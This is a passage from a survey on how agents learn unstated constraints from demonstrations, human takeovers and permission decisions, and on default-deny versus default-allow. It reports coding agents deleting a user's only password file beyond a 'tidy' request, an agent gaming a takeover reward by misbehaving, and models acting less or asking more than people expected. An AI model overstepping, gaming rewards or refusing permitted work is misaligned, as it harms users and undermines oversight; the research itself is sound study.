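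Researchers can sometimes measure the reward separately. In an experiment with 16 volunteers, Scobee and Sastry estimated the reward from walks across an empty floor, then looked for constraints in walks around an obstacle. Their method found the obstacle but marked only some of its cells as forbidden, and wrongly marked three cells outside it.

### Everything the demonstrator never did

On a larger floor, a ban may remove many possible routes. Scobee and Sastry look for the ban that removes the most probability without removing any demonstrated route. If any set of actions could be forbidden, the ban that removes the most is always a ban on everything the demonstrators did not do. The payments assistant who considered every possible policy failed in the same way, by memorising five payments.

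One remedy is to consider only a short list of plausible bans. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another, penalising large constraint sets. Scobee and Sastry repeatedly add the small ban that removes the most remaining probability, and stop when another ban would hardly improve the match between predicted and observed routes. The chosen bans remove at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size. However, the method cannot learn a rule that even one demonstration breaks.

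Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, use logic to infer what is forbidden. If a demonstrator always takes the best permitted route, any better route must cross something forbidden. They tested this on a U-shaped forbidden region in a grid of 25 cells, which has about 34 million possible sets of forbidden cells. After four demonstrations, 256 sets were consistent with the cells the demonstrator had crossed, but only 3 were also consistent with the better routes the demonstrator had passed up. These three differed only in whether the first, the second or both of two particular cells were forbidden. They could not be told apart because no task offered a better route that crossed just one of those cells.

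The inside of a forbidden region is harder to learn than its edge. For example, a walker must cross the water near the shore to reach the middle of a lake, so a ban on that water alone would explain why nobody goes further. Chou and colleagues proved that a learner can be certain a place is forbidden only if it lies within one step of the region's edge.

Real demonstrators seldom find the cheapest of all possible routes. A later method by the same researchers, in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020), requires only that no small change would improve the demonstration. It uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe such solutions mathematically. Suppose that a driver chooses a speed v, receives a reward r(v), and must obey a constraint of the form c(v) ≤ 0. At the chosen speed there must be a number λ ≥ 0 such that

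r′(v) = λ × c′(v) and λ × c(v) = 0.

If the driver always travels at 50 km/h but would gain from going faster, r′(50) is positive, so λ cannot be zero. Then c(50) must be zero, so the speed limit is exactly 50. If the driver would gain nothing from going faster, λ can be zero, and the learner learns only that 50 is allowed. The method can also estimate unknown parameters of the driver's costs, so the learner does not need to know the driver's goal completely.

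### Several goals, one constraint

A robot that only sees a person make toast might conclude that most of the kitchen cupboards are off limits, because the person never opens them. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) therefore combines demonstrations of several tasks that have different rewards but share a constraint. If someone washing dishes opens a cupboard, the shared constraint cannot forbid opening it.

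Their algorithm is a game between two players. For each task, the policy player looks for the most rewarding policy that the current constraint allows. The constraint player then chooses the constraint that penalises these policies most relative to the experts' policies, and the players repeat the process. For the single-task version, they proved that the algorithm eventually finds a policy at least as rewarding as the expert's and no less safe, up to an error that shrinks towards zero.

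This guarantee does not require the learner to find the real constraint. Kim and colleagues give a condition under which it could, but it requires as many different expert policies as there are combinations of situation and action, and the constraint must restrict every expert. A grid with 81 cells and eight moves would need 648 policies. Kim and colleagues consider recovering the exact constraint the wrong aim for realistic problems.

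*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows how a robot can find safe policies without knowing the demonstrators' goals. The paper considers constraints that limit an expected total, such as the minutes a driver spends too close to the car ahead. If two drivers stay within the limits, so does a driver who tosses a coin to decide which of them to imitate, because the expected totals lie between theirs. The robot can therefore use any policy in the *convex hull* of the demonstrations, meaning any policy whose expected totals are a weighted average of the demonstrators'. These policies are safe whatever the drivers wanted, even if they drove inefficiently.

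Lindner and colleagues proved that no larger set comes with this guarantee, so their method is a closure learner that uses policies instead of payments. Closure learning failed for half-planes, but it can succeed here if each driver acts optimally for some linear reward. The demonstrations are then corners of the safe set, which has finitely many. With ten corners, their bound gives about 1,060 demonstrations for a 95% chance that the learner loses no reward on a new task of the same kind. Kim and colleagues object that such a learner can only replay what it has seen and may do very badly on other tasks. The objection seems fair, since a learner that has only seen people make toast can't combine those demonstrations into a way to wash dishes.

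Lindner and colleagues proved that inferring a reward with penalties for unsafe actions cannot always replace inferring constraints. Suppose a driver gains from risky overtaking but may do it, on average, only once every two trips. The best permitted policy is to overtake on half of the trips. Any reward that makes this policy optimal must value overtaking and not overtaking equally, so it also makes overtaking on every trip optimal, which breaks the limit.

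### Too late to brake

A truck travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. A safe driver will never be 30 metres from a wall at that speed, even though the truck has not yet hit anything. The rules "do not hit the wall" and "do not get so close that you cannot stop" lead to the same driving, so safe demonstrations cannot show which one the driver has in mind.

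*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proved that inverse constraint learning recovers the *backward reachable tube*, the set of states in which failure has happened or has become unavoidable. Most researchers had assumed that it recovers only the failure states. The proof starts with a learner that has no constraint yet and acts partly at random, so it occasionally visits every state. The expert never enters the tube but is assumed to occasionally visit every state outside it. A classifier trained to distinguish the learner's visits from the expert's will therefore identify exactly the states in the tube. Real experts leave many safe states unvisited, and a learner may forbid those too.

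Qadri and colleagues tested the result with two simulated cars and a round obstacle, using about 200 pairs of starting points and destinations. One car could change its speed and direction about twice as much as the other. The constraint learned from the agile car was close to the obstacle itself, while the one learned from the sluggish car covered a larger area. The tubes calculated for the two cars differed in the same way. Qadri and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers overlooked the difference because they usually worked with agile systems.

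The tube depends on the demonstrator's vehicle, so the learned constraint may not suit another vehicle. A car that brakes twice as hard as the truck needs only 20 metres to stop, so the truck's constraint would keep it needlessly far from the wall. The car's constraint is harmless to a truck that plans ahead, because a truck that stays out of its own tube also stays out of the car's smaller one.

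Qadri and colleagues argue that a constraint learned from a moderately agile vehicle would make a sluggish one too cautious, but this does not follow if one tube lies inside the other, as they assume. They also propose collecting demonstrations from several vehicles and forbidding only the states that every learned constraint forbids. With the truck and the car, that leaves the car's tube, which still contains states where nothing has gone wrong yet. Recovering the wall itself would require a vehicle that can stop almost instantly, or several vehicles that are each better at avoiding the wall in different situations.

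### Artificial negatives

*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) described a way to produce negative examples without anyone breaking a rule. The learner first trains a model of how the robot moves, using only safe demonstrations. It then takes a stretch of 24 demonstrated actions, makes 64 random variations of it, and uses the model to predict the outcome of each. The learner treats a variation as a violation if it would have earned more than the original, including an estimate of later rewards.

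The reasoning is sound if the expert is optimal and the predictions are exact. If an altered version broke no rule, the expert could have followed it, continued in the best permitted way, and earned more, so the expert would not have been optimal. With the learned model, between 92% and 100% of the selected alternatives broke the hidden rule at some point, some only after several steps. In a task where a robot must not run too far backwards, none had broken the rule after one step, but 83% were breaking it by the last step.

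Zhang and colleagues combine these negatives with a version of the KKT conditions. In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the predicted and real forbidden regions, as a share of their combined area, averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also received data from possibly unsafe behaviour. In five tasks with simulated walking and running robots, the new method reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with ICSDICE. For a four-legged robot with a speed limit, violations fell from 88 to 3 per 1,000 steps, while the reward fell by about a tenth. The method learned the constraint from safe data alone, but it trained the final policies on a mixed dataset after using the constraint to remove steps classified as unsafe.

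Neither part of the method works well alone. The table shows what share of steps in the mixed collection each version would permit.

| Robot and hidden rule | Really permitted | Artificial negatives only | KKT conditions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 77% | 0% | 99% | 68% |
| Ant, limit on joint rotation | 63% | 0% | 89% | 53% |
| Hopper, limit on foot angle | 45% | 0% | 59% | 24% |
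| Half-cheetah, limit on running backwards | 51% | 0% | 39% | 36% |
| Walker, speed limit | 26% | 0% | 69% | 20% |

With artificial negatives alone, the learner forbids everything, because nothing in its training marks the demonstrated steps as safe. With the KKT conditions alone, it is usually too permissive. Combining the two brings it closer to the truth on average, though it still permits too little in all five tasks. In some tasks, it also has trouble distinguishing dangerous steps from safe ones. For the hopper, it gave a forbidden step a higher danger score than a permitted one only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

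The method depends heavily on knowing the reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the real reward with a network trained to predict its values, violations by the ant with limited joints rose from 15 to 89 per 1,000 steps. Training the network to match the slope of the reward as well reduced violations only to 67. A small error in the estimated reward can make a harmless action seem more rewarding than the expert's choice, which leads the method to infer that the action is prohibited.

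### Lower expectations for unfamiliar states

A learner can also avoid unfamiliar behaviour without working out an explicit constraint. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds on Scobee and Sastry's approach, using a classifier to estimate how likely each action is to be safe. The method multiplies these estimates to score a whole sequence, so 100 actions that each seem 99% safe score only 37% together. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) argue that this multiplication can make an agent too cautious and gives it no credit for returning to safety after a doubtful step.

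Their alternative, SafeQIL, uses *Q-values*, which estimate the total future reward after taking an action in a given state. A classifier estimates how likely a state is to be one of the demonstrated ones. The less likely this is, the more a penalty replaces the ordinary reward. The algorithm also discourages Q-values above that of a similar demonstrated state. An action that leads back to states like the demonstrated ones can still have a fairly high Q-value, so the agent has a reason to take it.

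They recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks. The table gives the average reward and the safety cost, which is zero if the agent breaks no rules.

| Task | Agent that ignores the rules | SafeQIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | reward 27.5, cost 49 | reward 5.3, cost 34 | reward 11.4, cost 0 |
| Circle within boundaries | reward 58.8, cost 392 | reward 27.1, cost 29 | reward 24.3, cost 0 |
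| Press buttons | reward 19.5, cost 299 | reward −3.8, cost 70 | reward 14.1, cost 0 |
| Push an object | reward 1.5, cost 245 | reward −0.6, cost 57 | reward 7.5, cost 0 |

SafeQIL broke the rules less than the unconstrained agent in every task, but it still broke them, and in three of the four tasks it received much less reward than the people it learned from. In the circling task, an earlier method reduced the cost to 5 with almost the same reward. SafeQIL also learns by acting in the environment, so it can cause real violations during training, which Zhang and colleagues' constraint learner avoids.

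### Prohibitions nobody is tempted to break

In Scobee and Sastry's simulated grid, one forbidden action was a diagonal move up and to the left. The destination lay to the right, so demonstrators would rarely have chosen that move even if it had been allowed. After 100 demonstrations, their method had found other constraints of several kinds but not this one.

Suppose the walker in the route example takes the 6-step route, and the only alternative is a forbidden route of 20 steps. A walker free to use either would choose the shorter one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−14)), which is almost exactly 1, so even a million demonstrations would favour the ban by only about 2.3 to 1. Chou and colleagues' method has a related difficulty with long straight walls. Someone walking alongside such a wall is already taking the shortest path, so there is no shorter, untaken route from which to infer the wall.

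Artificial negatives do not help when the forbidden act would have earned no extra reward, because Zhang and colleagues keep only the alternatives that would have earned more. Demonstrations of other tasks help if at least one demonstrator had something to gain from the forbidden act. A learner that stays within the convex hull of the demonstrations will not break the rule, but it also gives up harmless acts that no demonstrator wanted to perform.

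An undiscovered ban matters mainly when the robot's goal differs from that of the people it watched, because a robot with the same goal has no reason to break the ban either. For example, a manager who wants to save money never pays the same invoice twice, so the manager's past approvals contain no evidence of a rule against it. An assistant that learned from those approvals and was then told to clear the queue of invoices as fast as possible might pay some of them twice before anyone corrected it.

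## Interventions and refusals as rare negative examples, 2011 to 2026

If the assistant does pay an invoice twice, the manager's past approvals do not show it how to get the money back. Every agent that copies demonstrations has this problem, because a small mistake takes it into a situation the demonstrator never faced, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how fast such mistakes can accumulate. Suppose a copied policy errs with probability ε at each step while it stays in situations the expert visited, and a task takes T steps. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the agent would make about Tε of them. If it never recovers from a mistake, every later step goes wrong too. With ε at 1 in 1,000 and a task of 100 steps, the expected number of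 wrong steps rises from 0.1 to about 5. For 200 steps it is about 19, so doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the errors. In general, if the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, copying adds at most T²ε to the expert's total loss, and on some tasks the added loss does grow with the square of T.

More demonstrations may not help. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person's laps were all very similar, and an agent that copied them kept falling off the track no matter how many laps it had seen. In a Mario game, the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the agent that copied it never learned what to do when stuck against one.

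The remedy that Ross and colleagues presented at a conference in 2011 is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of them.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train again and repeat.

With about 1,000 new examples per round, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. DAgger's extra loss grows roughly as uTε, where ε is now the error in situations the learner itself reaches and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can soon steer back to the middle of the track, u is small and the extra loss grows in proportion to T, but if a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than for plain copying.

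### Taking the wheel

DAgger is awkward for human experts, who have to show how they would steer a car that responds to their steering only part of the time or not at all. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that this makes the experts' answers worse. In their human-gated version, the learner drives until the expert thinks the car is in danger. The expert then takes the wheel, brings the car back to safety and returns control. The learner trains only on these recoveries.

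Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a road with simulated parked cars about 30 metres apart. Each method started from 10,000 steps of human driving and received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. On a real test car, plain copying led to one collision and six departures from the road, DAgger to one of each, and HG-DAgger to none. Kelly and colleagues caution that they had too little data from the car for these differences to be statistically reliable.

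HG-DAgger does not train on the mistake that made the person take over, but it records how much several copies of the learner disagreed at that moment and uses the later records to set a danger threshold. In simulation, the trained car had about 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started below the threshold and 7.5 when it started above it. The timing of takeovers therefore contains information about danger, although HG-DAgger does not use it to choose actions.

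A learner trained only on a person's recoveries may copy them perfectly and still keep getting into trouble. *Expert Intervention Learning* (EIL), by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), therefore sorts the agent's steps into good and bad ones and learns a cost for each action. Steps well before a takeover must cost less than a fixed threshold, and the last steps before it must cost more. During the takeover, the person's action must cost less than any alternative.

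The real-world task was to teach a one-tenth-scale model car to take a sharp right turn. EIL needed 311 steps of human control, out of 1,120 total, before the car consistently avoided collisions. HG-DAgger needed only 223 out of 560, but its final policy steered much more jerkily. Plain copying still caused collisions after 1,680 steps. EIL therefore improved the real car's driving without reducing human effort, though in simulation it also needed less human control.

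### Learning when the rescuer is a poor driver

When a safety driver brakes hard just before a crash, the braking is a poor example of how to drive, but it shows that something had gone wrong. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of signal in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The step before a person takes over earns −1 and every other step earns 0, so the agent learns to avoid takeovers without having to copy what the person did next.

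In one simulation, a two-legged robot had a simulated supervisor that could walk only about 20% as well as a good reference policy. On a scale where the reference policy scores 100, RLIF scored 103 and HG-DAgger scored 12. When the supervisor intervened at random moments, RLIF scored 19, so most of the useful information was in the timing of the interventions. This supervisor was unusual because it walked badly but could rely on a separate and possibly much better judge of when the robot was going wrong. With a real person supervising, a robot arm learned to fit a peg into a tight hole in six rounds, or about 20 minutes, and then succeeded every time.

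Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, tried giving the agent a reward of +1 for each step under human control, and it learned to misbehave so that the person would keep taking over. Their method, PVP, sets values directly instead of giving this reward. During a takeover, it assigns +1 to the person's action and −1 to the agent's proposed action. Each remaining step gets a value slightly below that of the best next action, so values spread backwards from the takeovers.

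In a driving simulator, a person controlled 14,600 of PVP's 40,000 training steps, and the trained agent reached its destination on 86% of test drives. With HG-DAgger, the person controlled 39,000 of 51,000 steps and the agent succeeded on 5%. When PVP did not spread values backward, its success rate fell to 22%.

The four methods draw different conclusions from the same drive:

| Method | Person's actions during a takeover | Agent's steps just before it | Steps with no takeover |
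|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | copied | not used for training | not used for training |
| EIL | copied | bad | good enough |
| RLIF | experience to learn from, not a model to copy | −1 for the last step | 0 |
| PVP | +1, and −1 for what the agent would have done | value spread from later steps | value spread from later steps |

Under PVP's formula, a bad step gets a value close to +1 if the best action after it is the person's rescue, which has a value of +1. This is a weakness because PVP penalises what the agent would have done at the moment of danger, but not the steps that led there.

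### When people actually take over

RLIF's simulated supervisor intervened when the agent's latest action was clearly worse than the one the supervisor would have chosen. Luo and colleagues acknowledged that real people might behave differently, and *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) found that they do. Eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, for about 200,000 steps in all. The robot's individual actions were about as good just before takeovers as at other times, but its progress had usually stalled or reversed over the preceding steps. The people's corrections were also worse than ordinary human demonstrations and often followed a different plan from the one the robot eventually learned, such as gripping an object from the other side.

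Q-OIL therefore gives the person's actions a small bonus, which encourages the robot to explore them without imitating them closely. To stop the bonus from spreading back to the steps that made help necessary, Q-OIL keeps two estimates of future reward. It chooses actions using the estimate that includes the bonus and predicts the value of later steps using the one that doesn't. The bonus matters less as takeovers become rarer.

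When four people supervised simulated robots, Q-OIL did better than all five alternatives, and RLIF failed to learn in the time allowed. On a real two-armed robot, Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts, while a similar method without the bonus never succeeded. Q-OIL also needed fewer interventions. However, it has the advantage of a separate signal of whether the task succeeded, which RLIF and PVP were designed to do without.

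Other recent work tries to explain takeovers or reduce the need for them. *MILE* (2025) models why a person chooses not to intervene, so the robot also learns from steps that no one interrupts. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second learned agent decides when to take over, what to do and when to return control, with a person only as backup. This saves human effort, but the robot then learns partly from another program's decisions about what needs correcting.

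Counting takeovers is a poor way to measure progress, because a supervisor who stops paying attention also intervenes less. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that fewer interventions do not mean improvement if failures increase. It recommends recording both the action the robot proposed and the one it carried out, and separating takeovers that prevent harm from those that help finish a task.

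### How much does silence prove?

EIL treats most uninterrupted steps as good enough, and Peng and colleagues take a lack of intervention as a sign that the agent is doing what people want. Both approaches assume that the person pays attention throughout training. *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (2020) describes how exhausting this can be, since the supervisor has to watch constantly and react quickly without knowing how many corrections the robot will need.

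People also react late. If a robot acts ten times a second and its supervisor takes a second to respond, the faulty action came ten steps before the takeover. RLIF directly penalises only the last step before the takeover, though reinforcement learning passes some of that penalty back to earlier steps. On the model car, EIL marked the last 15 steps as bad, which would include the faulty action but also some harmless ones.

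Supervisors may also let minor faults pass. This is acceptable in EIL, which is meant only to produce driving that nobody feels the need to correct. In simulation, Spencer and colleagues found that intervening too readily made more work for the supervisor and kept the learner from making useful mistakes, while intervening too rarely taught the learner too little. When the supervisor was inconsistent, the learner stopped improving before it drove well.

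Suppose that a supervisor catches 30% of bad actions and never interrupts a good one. An agent has done something ten times without interruption, and at first it was equally likely to be acceptable or not. How much the agent has learned depends on why the supervisor misses the other 70%:

| How the supervisor catches 30% | Chance that a bad action passes ten times | Chance that the action is acceptable |
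|---|---|---|
| Every repetition has a separate 30% chance of being caught | 3% | 97% |
| Catches 60% of repetitions for half of all kinds of fault, and none for the rest | 50% | 67% |
| Always catches 30% of the kinds of fault, and never the rest | 70% | 59% |

After a single repetition, the answer is 59% in every row. In the last row, the other nine repetitions don't change it, and more repetitions wouldn't either. A manager who never looks at payments under 50 euros will let the assistant pay small invoices twice for years, which gives the assistant no evidence that this is allowed. Most real supervisors have habits about what they check, so the independence assumed in the first row seems unlikely.

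A takeover is stronger evidence than the lack of one, even from a supervisor who sometimes interrupts good actions. If the supervisor interrupts 30% of bad actions and 5% of good ones, one takeover multiplies the odds that the action was bad by six. One uninterrupted repetition of the action divides those odds by only 0.95/0.7, or about 1.4. Six independent repetitions would still cancel the takeover, much as a few ordinary replies from a parent cancelled the evidence from one repetition of a child's sentence.

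### Approving an agent's requests

If an agent based on a language model asks permission before it acts, the user's refusal is an explicit negative example. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, studied whether a program could learn to answer such requests for the user. They recruited 205 people to train an imaginary assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share data, such as an address or a passport number, with a tool. The possible answers were always, just this once, not this time and never. In five questions, the assistant asked for some data that the task did not need.

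People found it hard to tell when a request was unnecessary. When they believed that a task needed the data, they agreed to share it 89% of the time if they were right and 78% of the time if they were wrong. An approval therefore raises the odds that the data were needed by a factor of only about 1.1, while a refusal roughly doubles the odds that they were not. Mistaken approvals are a problem if the agent is trying to learn what a task requires, but they are still correct examples if it only has to predict what the user will click.

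Wu and colleagues built a predictor of this second kind. It gives a language model some of the user's earlier decisions and combines the model's answer with the decisions of similar users. Other people's choices are useful because many users follow simple rules. About 85% of participants allowed everything or refused everything for entertainment, but fewer than half did so for finance or travel.

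The predictor was right 85.1% of the time. If the published precision and recall refer to approvals, 92.8% of the approvals it predicted were real, and it found 85.2% of the real ones. These figures imply that about 70% of the decisions were approvals, so approving every request would already have been right about 70% of the time. They also imply that the predictor would have shared about 15% of what users wanted to withhold. Without any of the user's earlier decisions, it was right only 66.9% of the time. When it decided only the requests it was confident about and left the rest to the user, it was right 94.4% of the time.

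The participants were also answering questions about an imaginary assistant, with none of their own data at risk. People using a real one might approve more readily if they were in a hurry to book a flight, or be more careful if their own passport was involved.

Refusals also need interpretation. Participants withheld passport information in 54% of requests and a child's name in 65%, although tasks often require such details. They may have distrusted the tool or preferred to type the details themselves. An assistant that treated each refusal as evidence that passport information was unnecessary would soon fail at tasks that require it, such as booking an international flight.

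## Permitted or forbidden by default? From 1975 to agents in 2026

An assistant will get requests that its past approvals and refusals don't cover, however many it has collected, so it needs a rule for them. A *default-deny* rule forbids any action that nobody has mentioned or demonstrated, while a *default-allow* rule permits it. Computer security had a standard answer decades before AI assistants could take actions such as paying invoices.

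### Permission rather than exclusion

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight design principles for protecting information in computers. Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, was still teaching them more than forty years later. One of them, *fail-safe defaults*, is to base access on permission rather than exclusion. Saltzer and Schroeder credit it to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. Under this principle, a program can open a file only if someone has given it permission. The designers of a large system will overlook some files, and those files are safer closed than open.

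Saltzer and Schroeder also considered what happens when someone makes a mistake. Suppose a company keeps a list of permitted payments and a clerk forgets to include train tickets. The first employee whose ticket is rejected will complain, and the clerk will correct the list. If the company keeps a list of forbidden payments and the clerk forgets gift cards, payments for them go through, and nobody who receives a card has a reason to report it. This is the subset problem, and a forgotten entry causes it only under default-allow.

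In *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, Massacci objects that this reasoning assumes people use computers to obtain information. Denying such a request does no harm, because the user still knows as much as before. But if software controls a machine, denying someone control leaves the machine doing whatever it was doing. In March 2019, the pilots of an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 Max tried to override anti-stall software that was relying on faulty sensors. By Massacci's account, the software refused the override nine seconds later and sent the plane into its final dive.

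Default-allow would not solve this, because it would also let a hijacker take the controls. Massacci cites a US government catalogue of security measures that includes selecting an appropriate failure mode but has no guidance on how to do so. The objection applies to office work too. An assistant that stops halfway through moving payroll to a new bank may leave staff unpaid, so refusing the next step is not always the cautious choice.

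### How people fill the gap

A parent who tells a child not to play in the living room has said nothing about the kitchen. A *closure principle* determines whether actions the rules don't mention are permitted or forbidden. (This differs from the closure of a set of examples.) *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues, 2023) describes two such principles. Under *residual prohibition*, or default-deny, anything not explicitly permitted is forbidden. Under *natural liberty*, or default-allow, anything not explicitly forbidden is permitted.

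In 2018 Shaun Nichols and Gerald Gaus proposed that people decide whether unmentioned actions are allowed or forbidden by considering why a teacher would state a particular rule. They assumed *pedagogical sampling*, in which the teacher knows the rules and states the most informative ones. Such a teacher will mention the few prohibitions if nearly everything is allowed, and the few permissions if nearly everything is forbidden. As this predicts, participants who heard only prohibitions concluded that everything else was allowed, and those who heard only permissions concluded that everything else was forbidden.

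Stegall and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 adults and extended it. Participants read about a farm with four barns and a book with only two rules for mice, about the red barn and the yellow barn. They rated whether a mouse was permitted to visit the green barn, from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible). Another 40 adults read rules about what mice must do, and 103 children aged four to six heard a simpler version.

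| Rules about the red and yellow barns | Adults' rating of the green barn | Children who said the green barn was okay |
|---|---|---|
| Mice may visit them | 1.93 | 11 of 34 |
| Mice must not visit them | 5.74 | 25 of 35 |
| Mice must visit them | 4.02 | 10 of 33 |

The result for the children's answers to the permission rules narrowly missed statistical significance. With the prohibition rules, older children were more likely than younger ones to say that the green barn was okay. Adults and children differed most about obligations. The children mostly thought that mice who had to visit two barns could not visit a third. The adults' average rating was not reliably above the midpoint of 3.5, and their ratings varied almost as widely as the scale allows, so they evidently disagreed with one another.

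Nichols and Gaus also taught some people one permission and one prohibition. These people still tended to infer that other actions were allowed, but less so when an action might do harm. Gaus used experiments like these to support a general presumption of liberty, which holds that people are free to act unless someone can justify stopping them. Brennan and Freiman reply in *How not to argue for the presumption of liberty* (2024) that the results do not show that people share this presumption. Their reply seems right, since the same people will adopt either default depending on which rules they hear.

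### Is a demonstration a permission?

The participants also had an advantage that an agent rarely has, because they knew that the book contained only two rules. They could therefore be sure that nobody had forgotten the green barn. Someone who pays a bill in front of an assistant has not told it that the day's payments are everything the company allows.

Suppose a helpful teacher has a 90% chance of mentioning a permission if everything else is forbidden, and a 10% chance if everything else is allowed. Each permission the teacher states multiplies the odds in favour of default-deny by nine, so two permissions multiply them by 81. A manager who pays the rent because it is due would pay it under either default, so the payment doesn't change the odds, as in weak sampling.

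A demonstration can work like a stated permission if the demonstrator chose it in order to teach. A manager who trains an assistant by going through three invoices probably chose those three for what the assistant could learn from them. The size principle, by contrast, assumes that examples are sampled at random. An assistant that learns from old records has no teacher choosing its examples, so it should not treat the records as a list of permissions.

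Stegall and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Marco Schmidt and others in which three-year-olds inferred a social norm from seeing a single action, without being taught it. Adults nearby can correct a child who makes this inference wrongly, but an agent with the same habit would treat every routine as a rule and refuse a great deal of harmless work.

Instructions are harder to interpret than permissions. "Clean up my Downloads folder" requires an action, like the rule that mice must visit the red barn. Adults disagreed about what such rules imply for actions they don't mention, so a user and an agent can understand the same instruction differently without either being careless.

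### Act, ask or refuse

An agent that can ask does not have to choose a default for every case. Suppose that an action brings a benefit of 1 if it is permitted and does harm of 50 if it is not, and that asking costs the user 0.2 in time and annoyance. Let p be the probability that the action is permitted, and suppose that the user always answers correctly. The expected values are

- refuse: 0
- ask: p − 0.2
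- act: p − 50(1 − p) = 51p − 50.

The agent should refuse when p is below 0.2, ask when p is between 0.2 and 0.996, and act when p is above 0.996. At the upper threshold, the expected harm from acting, 50(1 − p), equals the 0.2 penalty for asking a question.

| Probability that the action is permitted | Refuse | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −44.9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | −24.5 |
| 0.98 | 0 | 0.78 | −0.02 |
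| 0.999 | 0 | 0.799 | 0.949 |

An agent needs very good evidence to act without asking here. Ten uninterrupted repetitions would not be enough, because they could give it at most 97% confidence.

The thresholds depend heavily on how much harm a mistake would do. If the user can undo the action, so that the loss from a mistake is only 2, the agent can act once p is above 0.9. If the loss is less than 0.25, asking is never the best choice. This dependence on harm may be why people in Nichols and Gaus's experiments were less willing to assume that a potentially harmful action was allowed.

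If nobody is available to answer, the agent must either act or refuse, and acting is better only when p is above 50/51, or about 0.98. In practice this is default-deny. The result changes if refusing can also do harm, which is Massacci's objection. If failing to take a permitted action does harm of 100, as it might when the heating has failed in winter, the agent should act whenever p is above 50/151, or about 0.33.

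### What agents do with actions nobody mentioned

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction and a proposed action. The model could act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. Twelve pairs of scenarios differed only in the instruction. In one pair, the proposed action was to move a meeting, and the instruction was either "Move Project Sync to 3 PM" or a request to review the calendar and report any conflicts. When the instruction did not include the action, every model chose to act less often, by 78 to 100 percentage points.

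The models were stricter than the people who labelled the scenarios. The labellers, three computer science students, voted to act 81% of the time when the instruction included the action and 53% of the time when it did not. In eight of the twelve scenarios where the instruction did not include the action, at least two of the three still voted to act. Their answers suggest that people expect some initiative from an assistant, though three students cannot represent users in general.

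Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks that models had to carry out themselves, with simulated tools and an option to ask the user. All ten models asked less often than when they had judged the same cases. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The cause is unclear, because the tool version also left out the proposed action and any mention of permission. Still, a model's answers about when it would ask are evidently a poor predictor of how often it will.

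Three of the models were also tested on decisions that a written policy settled, and their accuracy was at least 97%. So they can follow a rule about permission when they have one, and the difficult cases are those that no rule covers.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often programming agents go beyond a harmless request. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to quickly tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old-looking file with the only copy of some passwords. Three of four agent products deleted the passwords.

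Agents overstepped less often when the prompt spelled out what the user had agreed to. In 76 paired scenarios, Claude Code running GLM-4.6 never overstepped when the prompt included this information, but did so in 17.1% of runs when it was omitted. Omitting it also raised the rate with two other models, by 12 and 17 percentage points. These scenarios were hand-picked, however. In a larger set that also varied the wording, files and other features, the difference with GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 points.

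The choice of product mattered more than this. The table shows the share of runs on 500 scenarios in which an agent overstepped, for three models in each of four products.

| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Qu and colleagues say OpenHands' rates are low because it asks before it continues. OpenHands also completed 75% of its tasks, slightly more than the others, although its figures exclude runs that timed out. The benchmark is meant to show what agents do with their permission gates disabled, so people who leave the gates on may see fewer such actions. The automatic scoring was also somewhat harsh. A person checked a sample and found that about a quarter of the flagged runs in it were acceptable, all in one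 type of scenario.

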